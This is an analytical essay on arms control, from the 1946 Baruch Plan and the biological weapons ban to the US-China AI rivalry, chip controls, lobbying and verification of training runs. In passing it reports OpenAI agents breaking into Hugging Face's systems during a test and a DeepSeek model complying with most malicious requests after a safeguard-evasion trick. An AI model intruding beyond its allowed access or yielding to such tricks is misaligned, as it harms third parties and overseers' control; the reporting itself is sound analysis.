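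On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed Baruch's order of controls first and disarmament second. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, while committees worked out how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) quotes the judgement that this "really constituted no plan at all".

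In December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the report from going further. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Who had to trust first?

The stag hunt shows why the order of the steps mattered. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and go without a bomb while the United States kept its own until the last stage. If the Americans finished the process, Moscow would get 4, the payoff for mutual restraint. If they stopped halfway, it would get 0. Refusing the plan and building a bomb would get it 2, so Moscow should have accepted only if it thought the Americans were more than 50 per cent likely to finish.

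Washington faced the same problem with Gromyko's plan, but with a higher threshold. A government that expects to keep its monopoly gets a payoff of 3 by refusing, because it is armed and its rival is not. It should accept only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the other side will comply. Many American officials expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. Washington therefore underestimated its rival in 1946, the reverse of threat inflation, which made an agreement less attractive.

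The first step in the 1946 plan was dangerous for the Soviet Union, even though small steps usually make a bargain safer. A list of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have been a list of targets. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once.

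Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. If Stalin mainly wanted safety, this was what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma. More American openness might have helped a little, because Soviet leaders would have learned that the threat was smaller than they feared. A US war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. American officials did not want to tell Soviet leaders this precisely because it would have reduced their fear.

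The veto took up much of the debate but mattered far less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

### Would Stalin have given up his bomb?

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms can't have caused the programme, though the bombing of Hiroshima may have.

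Soviet cables from late 1946, which David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show some movement on inspection. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But Molotov cited American criticism as his reason, and he put the inspectors under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The change looks more like a response to bad publicity than a new willingness to admit foreign inspectors.

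Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, which suggests that no offer could have worked. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This reason fits the security dilemma, since Stalin expected no restraint in return.

Britain shared America's political system and had worked on the wartime bomb under secret agreements that promised further cooperation. Truman interpreted those promises narrowly in 1946, and Britain went on to test its own bomb in 1952. A great power could therefore want the bomb without being communist. But Britain also voted for the American plan, so ideology may help to explain why Moscow rejected international control. Skobel'tsyn expected the new authority to be American in practice, and the authority would have owned plants and mines inside the Soviet Union. As Uchaev and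 Kvartalnov would expect, a plan made on behalf of humanity challenged state sovereignty.

### Congress and the choice of Baruch

Truman chose Baruch to deal with a political problem at home. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent did not expect the United States to keep it for long. News of a Soviet atomic spy ring followed in February 1946. Conservatives trusted Baruch, and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. Wu reports that, in return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without the consent of Congress.

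Truman had therefore made a treaty easier to ratify but harder to negotiate. Baruch rewrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. He chose mostly bankers as his deputies, and the experts behind the report declined to continue under him. His public emphasis on the veto also left him little room to compromise.

In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing industrial information with any foreign country until Congress declared that international safeguards were effective. An approved treaty could override the act, so an agreement was still possible, but foreign governments could easily read the act as a plan to keep the American nuclear monopoly.

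Voters had a less obvious influence. They wanted the soldiers home, and by April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million. This demand had nothing to do with atomic energy, but it left so few troops to defend Western Europe that giving up the bomb looked more dangerous to American officials.

These pressures explain the tone of the American offer better than its failure. Like Baruch's plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report left the bombs in American hands until the end of the process and set no date for the United States to stop making them. Without Baruch, Stalin would probably have received a more polite offer with much the same sequence of steps.

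### Could any American offer have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, and they doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. They think success would have required very different conditions, such as equal military power, fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or a Soviet Union willing to accept second place. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

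They are probably right, but the United States never made the offer that would have best tested their view. It could have offered to stop making bombs during the talks and to reveal its stockpile at the same time as the Soviet Union revealed its mines. It had about seven bombs, so it would have risked much less than officials imagined. If Stalin had refused that offer as well, historians would have better evidence that he wanted the bomb for its own sake, or could not be reassured. Congress might well have objected, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

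### Why Nixon could give up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced, without waiting for a Soviet promise, that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The following February he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The decision came out of the first full policy review in more than a decade. Public criticism had grown since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May 1969. The agencies had to say what the weapons were for, and they had trouble answering. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can spread to one's own side. The United States could also deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons,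 and the speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people across a huge area. Their effectiveness gave Washington another reason to renounce biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others warned that germs could give poor countries a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would. The United States already had nuclear bombs, so it would gain if nobody developed the cheaper weapon.

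Nuclear weapons made it safe for the United States to give up biological weapons unilaterally, so Nixon didn't need to trust Moscow or put humanity before his country.

Biological weapons also had few defenders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but Laird, the State Department and Nixon's science advisers disagreed. No branch of the armed forces needed the weapons for its main mission, and no large company or group of senators depended on them for contracts. Chemical weapons went through the same review, but Nixon renounced only their first use and kept the stockpile, along with the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The Soviet threat was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. But soldiers both saw more use for chemical weapons and had more invested in them, and the comparison doesn't show how much each reason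 mattered.

### Why did the Soviet Union sign and then cheat?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1974.

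The Soviet Union also signed the ban, and around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons alongside the military's laboratories. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls it the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

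Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme continued. The CIA had also kept a small amount of shellfish toxin, against Nixon's orders. Without inspections, Soviet leaders could not easily check whether the American programme had ended.

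But fear explains the programme poorly. By 1972 the Soviet Union could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, just as the United States could, so it didn't need germs to deter one. Contrary evidence also failed to end the suspicion. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one. Alibek emigrated in 1992 and had reason to present himself well, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet violations that year.

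Scientists and ministries had more lasting reasons to want the programme. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that gene technology could produce new weapons, which brought his field money and modern equipment. The army gained new agents, and the Military-Industrial Commission gained more factories to coordinate. Secrecy protected them all from a review like Nixon's, which had examined what American biological weapons were for.

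The interests of scientists and ministries explain who proposed the programme and why it lasted, but Soviet leaders still had to approve it, and they may simply have wanted an advantage. An unverified ban gives an opportunity to a state that prefers a lead to mutual restraint, because its rival has disarmed and can't prove that the state hasn't.

### The verification protocol of 2001

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk.

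The first objection was reasonable. A vaccine plant can switch to anthrax quickly, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. But American allies such as Britain and Germany faced the same danger and supported the protocol. American drug makers lobbied hard against routine visits, but these allies had large drug companies too, so the industry's fears can't fully explain the American position.

The size and secrecy of its biodefence work set the United States apart. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it and that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment. American officials considered this work defensive and legal, but inspectors from other countries might not have agreed. The agencies involved therefore had good reason to prefer a treaty without visits. So did the new administration,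 which was sceptical of arms control in general.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 despite its intrusive inspections, after the American chemical industry had helped design them and supported the treaty. Drug companies, by contrast, thought they had more to lose from inspectors, who might see a valuable microbe or process. China, Iran and others also had objections in 2001, but the American rejection saved them from having to defend those objections.

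### How the explanations score

These ratings are judgements about how much each explanation adds to an account of the episode.

| Explanation | Atomic control, 1946 | Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Soviet programme after 1972 | US rejection of the protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Strong: neither side would expose itself first | Partial: nuclear weapons made lone restraint safe | Partial: suspicion was real but outlasted the evidence | Weak: allies facing the same danger backed the protocol |
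| Arms makers and agencies | Partial: the US military opposed control | Strong: the weapons had few defenders | Strong: scientists, army and ministries all gained | Strong: biodefence agencies and drug makers had secrets to protect |
| Threat inflation | Weak: Americans underestimated Soviet science | Weak | Partial: officials kept alleging an American programme | Weak |
| Elections | Partial: rapid demobilisation made the bomb more valuable | Partial: public criticism prompted the review | None | Weak |
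| Ratification | Partial: Congress influenced the choice of Baruch | None: Nixon needed no vote | None | Weak: the protocol never reached the Senate |
| Ideology | Partial: Moscow expected a capitalist authority | Weak | Partial: hard to separate from distrust | Partial: the administration disliked such treaties |
| Constructed identity | Partial: control threatened sovereignty | Weak | Weak | Weak |

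Sears counts atomic control as a failure and the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. His theory is that the great powers agreed that biological weapons threatened humanity, whereas in 1946 each saw the other as the greater danger. Belfield asks whether a treaty can count as a success when one of its main sponsors broke it on a large scale.

Sears is right that the ban succeeded if success means that the great powers agreed to outlaw a whole class of weapon, and the ban has probably discouraged many other countries from trying to build such weapons. But of the two great powers, only the United States acted on the agreement, and even its case fits his theory awkwardly, because Nixon gave up the weapons largely for reasons of national security. His decision shows that a great power can remove a threat to humanity while still fearing its rival, if it has a better weapon and few people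 at home object. Neither condition held in 1946, when the atomic bomb was the best weapon the United States had.

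## What drives the AI rivalry between the United States and China?

Neither of the conditions that let Nixon give up biological weapons holds for advanced AI. Many officials in Washington expect AI to become a better weapon than the alternatives, and some of the world's richest companies are building it.

Americans often describe the AI rivalry between the United States and China as a race that one of them will win decisively. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The finish line in such accounts is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far outperform them.

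### A prize for coming first

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this belief can create a security dilemma. AI already helps programmers build better AI. If each generation speeds up the next, a country with a lead of a few months might suddenly pull far ahead. It might then be able to find its rival's missile submarines or shoot down the rival's missiles, so a state that held back alone could lose its ability to retaliate. Each side would also struggle to tell how far along the other was, because AI is much harder to count than missiles.

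In the stag hunt, the belief makes holding back alone much worse, say −4 instead of 0. It may also make racing alone better than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3. No amount of trust would then make a state hold back. But Rendall and his co-authors add that people might lose control of the AI itself, a danger that nuclear weapons did not pose. Suppose losing control would be worth −20 to each country, and has a 10 per cent chance of happening if one country races and 20 per cent if both do.

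| | Payoff if AI stays under control | Payoff with the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Only the rival races | −4 | −5.6 |
| Only this state races | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | −2.4 |
| Chance of the rival's restraint needed for holding back | No chance is high enough | Above 68% |

The risk of losing control of AI makes the rivalry a stag hunt again, with almost the same threshold for cooperation as before. But a government that thinks the risk is half as great needs to be 95 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. Two governments that fear each other equally may therefore choose differently because only one of them believes the warnings about AI.

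Some analysts doubt that the first country to reach AGI would win. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu traces the Biden administration's policy partly to the fear that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good. But Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The rivalry has continued under officials who don't believe AGI is near, so fear of losing a race to it can't be the only cause.

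### Chips and countermeasures

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington had previously targeted particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the new controls a decisive shift because they covered the computing power behind all leading AI systems. Washington added restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

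China adapted to the American chip restrictions. The company DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with them, for the models that startled investors in January 2025. Beijing also retaliated in December 2024, one day after Washington announced new chip restrictions, by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

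The timing fits the security dilemma well. An export control is harder to present as defensive than most weapons. Britain could say that its navy protected trade, but an export control works by holding the rival back, so Beijing could feel threatened without misreading American intentions. However, China's drive to make its own chips predates the controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan a year later.

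Since then, American policy has not looked like that of a government racing for survival. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. It planned to take 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). It later let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, with conditions.

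### Democracy against autocracy

The paper *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, argues on ideological grounds that the political system in which the best AI is created will shape the rules for using it. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go. AI could do much of this work instead, and the paper cites China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang as an early example.

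Anthropic therefore wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It asks Washington to stop chip smuggling and to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on those answers.

Anthropic believes a large American lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race are tempted to release models before testing them properly. But a Chinese planner could use the same argument for a Chinese lead. If each government feels safe only when it is well ahead, the two are in a deep security dilemma.

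Washington's dealings with other autocracies suggest that ideology is not its main motive. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to plans for a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates that would use advanced American chips. Anthropic accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund the same year. Both decisions are consistent with fear of one strong rival, but not with a policy of keeping powerful AI away from autocrats. Anthropic says it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. This is reasonable, but it makes China's power as important as its political system.

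### What companies gain

Liu's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The preprint traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

One of Liu's examples is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use. The China argument may therefore have mattered less than the firm hoped.

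Defence contractors had more direct reasons to raise the alarm. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Liu notes that Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion. But Wang testified in July 2023, after Scale had won its deal, so the dates don't support a simple exchange of testimony for money. Palantir's $10 billion is a ten-year ceiling on an agreement that combined dozens of existing contracts. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, but that was only about 0.2 per cent of its total request.

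The best example of threat inflation is from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Companies also brought the rivalry into debates about regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often cited competition between countries and that several senators then took up their argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also wrote of international competition.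 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included looser copyright rules.

Politicians had their own reasons to worry about China, though. Congress created a national security commission on AI in 2018, five years before these hearings. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, so the industry was already involved. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes that narrative largely to officials and policy experts who see AI as vital to national security. Companies seem to have used and strengthened an existing fear.

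### Companies on both sides

If the industry were driving the rivalry, it would help if the industry agreed on what it wanted.

| Company | What it wants | How it would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fewer controls on chip sales | More sales to China |
| AMD | Controls on the most advanced chips, but wide exports of American technology | Sales of its other chips abroad |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls and stricter safety rules | Weaker Chinese competitors |
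| Andreessen Horowitz | Light federal rules | Lower costs for the companies it invests in |
| Palantir | More AI in the military | Government contracts |

Commercial interest explains what each company asks the government for, but not which companies the government listens to. Biden's controls limited what Nvidia could sell in China, and when Trump blocked sales of its H20 chip there in 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion. A lobby that could create a rivalry between great powers should have been able to prevent those restrictions. Nvidia's position improved partly because David Sacks, Trump's chief White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed with the company that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips.

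Business interests weakened one of the main instruments of the rivalry when Nvidia secured the resumption of H20 sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this angered Washington's national security experts. Companies that depend on military work have the opposite interest, and their numbers are growing. Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) identifies the boom in defence technology and "patriotic tech" as trends that could make the race more securitised.

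### AI money in the 2026 elections

The American elections of November 2026 tested how much influence the AI industry could buy. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

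| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Supported candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before the results of two of Leading the Future's races were known. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* describes the largest failure. The network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

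Leading the Future had more success in a Democratic primary in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. But OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

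*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) explains that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. These voters turned against the AI industry, but not necessarily against the rivalry with China. Many were worried about electricity bills and jobs, and Public First's best-known backer wants tighter chip controls. If industry money has been sustaining the rivalry, the rivalry should ease once the new Congress sits in January 2027. If Congress regulates AI companies more strictly but remains just as hostile to China, that would be evidence against the industry explanation.

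### The race between companies

Between July and September 2026, employees and leaders of American AI laboratories called for slower AI development. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him. Trump replied that a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI under control. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", although he got six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord.

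Washington did not slow down when Amodei and Altman, who run two of the leading AI companies, asked it to. This is some evidence that it isn't racing only because AI companies told it to, but other companies had not changed their minds. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei and Altman also had a stake in the outcome, since a rule that slows everyone equally helps whoever is ahead.

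Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. This matters because one government can regulate them all. Suppose three American companies are each one month apart, and the best Chinese company is eight months behind the leader. If only the leader stops for three months, it falls to third place. If a law makes all three stop for three months, their order stays the same and the leader is still five months ahead of the Chinese company.

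Washington could therefore slow its own companies without trusting Beijing, as long as they stayed ahead. A nine-month pause would put the Chinese company in front, and the security dilemma would return. The real American lead is uncertain, though Anthropic reports estimates of at least several months. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American models, an American pause would slow them too.

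Fear of China can explain why Washington rejects a long pause, but it explains less well why Washington rejects a short one that binds all American companies. Company lobbying, investors' financial stakes and Trump's own dislike of regulation better explain that.

### What China is doing

China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, launched in August 2025. It mostly promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals and public offices, and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu considers this cautious, and adds that the Chinese term sounds more like "general-purpose" AI. She also reports that Beijing has not centralized control of the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

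Public plans are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. The Soviet Union, for example, did not announce its germ weapons programme. The absence of a central computing project is better evidence, because large data centres need buildings and power lines that outsiders can see.

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Liu thinks they spend too little to be serious rivals in such a race, and notes that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling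 to the United States.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, American export controls helped cause the behaviour that sceptics cite as evidence that China isn't racing, and China might behave differently if it had the chips.

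Much of what China does with AI has domestic causes. China's population is ageing, and the government wants economic growth. Provincial officials want new industries that will help their careers. Xi Jinping complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The Communist Party wants AI for surveillance, but it also requires chatbots to follow the official line, so it has its own reasons to dislike a system that nobody can control. In Richardson's equations, these motives belong to the term that doesn't depend on the rival.

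### A fiction or a real threat?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" and argues that people and organisations connected with the United States constructed almost all of it. Anthropic argues for taking China seriously, saying that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms and that prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by last year. When testers in an American government test used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

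These two views are less opposed than they look. Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finishing line, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some rivalry over AI is inevitable for now. They deny that China is trying to reach AGI first, whereas Anthropic argues that advanced Chinese AI would be dangerous whatever Beijing is trying to do. Both claims can be true. Chinese hacking and military AI are good reasons for better defences, and perhaps for chip controls, but they don't show that losing a few months would be disastrous.

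People on both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and its complaints about distillation concern its own products. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* accuses Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres, of unwittingly helping Beijing by attacking AI infrastructure. The accusation makes a domestic argument about data centres look like a question of loyalty.

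Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. It also funds the centre where Liu works, as she discloses. The race narrative is an obstacle to the safety measures that such a foundation supports. But Coefficient Giving also has close links with Anthropic, and it funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Liu says helped shape Biden's policy. Since it has funded both sides of the argument, its funding probably did not determine Liu's conclusion.

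A more serious weakness is that much of the sceptical case comes from the same few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the preprint and the article in The Wire China. Hashim, who also co-wrote the preprint, edits Transformer. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but they are not fully independent because they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

The narrative could still become self-fulfilling. An article summarised by the British International Studies Association (BISA) finds that the United States sees itself as a global AI leader under challenge, mainly from China. A government with that view of itself is likely to treat any Chinese success as a threat. Chinese officials also read American policy papers. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said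 that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

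## What does each explanation imply for governing AI risk?

Each explanation of the rivalry implies a different remedy. Gentler language from Washington might have helped Chinese advocates of guardrails, but it would not stop an American company from profiting from a race or a Chinese general from fearing defeat in one. Few of these remedies have a track record in AI, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, and applying it to AI is an inference.

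### Inspections and warnings

If the two governments race because they fear each other, each needs better evidence of what the other is doing. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to monitor than most software development. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model) proposes a method. Each chip would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check the log. Governments would also track who owned each chip.

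Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a banned training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. But they will find nothing if the country does the training in an undeclared data centre.

Suppose a government thought there was a 60 per cent chance that its rival was showing restraint, and an inspection then found nothing wrong. The government's new estimate should depend on how likely a cheating rival would be to use a hidden data centre.

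| Chance that a cheat would use a hidden data centre | Estimate of the rival's restraint after a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 62% |

In the previous section's example, a government that feared losing control of AI needed to be more than 68 per cent sure that its rival would comply, and one that thought the danger half as great needed to be 95 per cent sure. Only the more worried government could therefore rely on inspections if a cheating rival had an even chance of hiding its chips. Finding hidden data centres, through satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales, matters more than checking the known ones thoroughly.

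The 1987 missile treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. It is limited evidence for AI, because developers can rent computing power over the internet, and better software can double what that computing power achieves. A reciprocal limit on training runs would therefore need frequent revision. It could also expire every six months unless both sides renewed it, so neither side would risk much by trying it.

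States have to give up less to warn each other about accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might lead to nuclear war. In 1972 they agreed on rules for their warships at sea, and officers from both navies kept meeting to review incidents even when relations deteriorated badly in the early 1980s.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for an AI version, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests accidents that do great physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

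None of this works if the real cause is a ruling coalition that profits enough from racing.

### Making companies answer for their claims

If companies sustain the rivalry by exaggerating it, the government needs advice from people who don't profit from it. In Transformer, Yi-Ling Liu argues that good policy starts with an accurate picture of China. She describes Congress's national security commission on AI as stacked with industry insiders, which would make it a poor source for that picture. In 2021 the commission called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with AI companies.

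Congress once had a more independent adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect missile shield was so unlikely that policy should not be based on it. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but it refused. Congress kept funding the shield anyway, and in 1995 it closed the office to save money. Politicians can ignore independent advice even when it exposes a weak claim.

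Disclosure has similar limits. Liu reports that Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Viewers might have trusted the advertisements less if they had known about Meta's funding. But voters in the 2026 midterms knew a good deal about the industry's spending and did not obviously change their minds about China.

Liability would affect the companies' profits directly. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts hold AI developers liable for harm even when they were not negligent. He would add punitive damages when an accident shows that the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

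In the earlier example, the ruling coalition gained a private benefit of 1.5 from arming, and no inspection result would have led it to hold back. If liability cut that benefit to 0.3, the coalition would hold back once it was more than 77 per cent sure that its rival would too. Liability might then make inspections useful, though neither would be enough alone.

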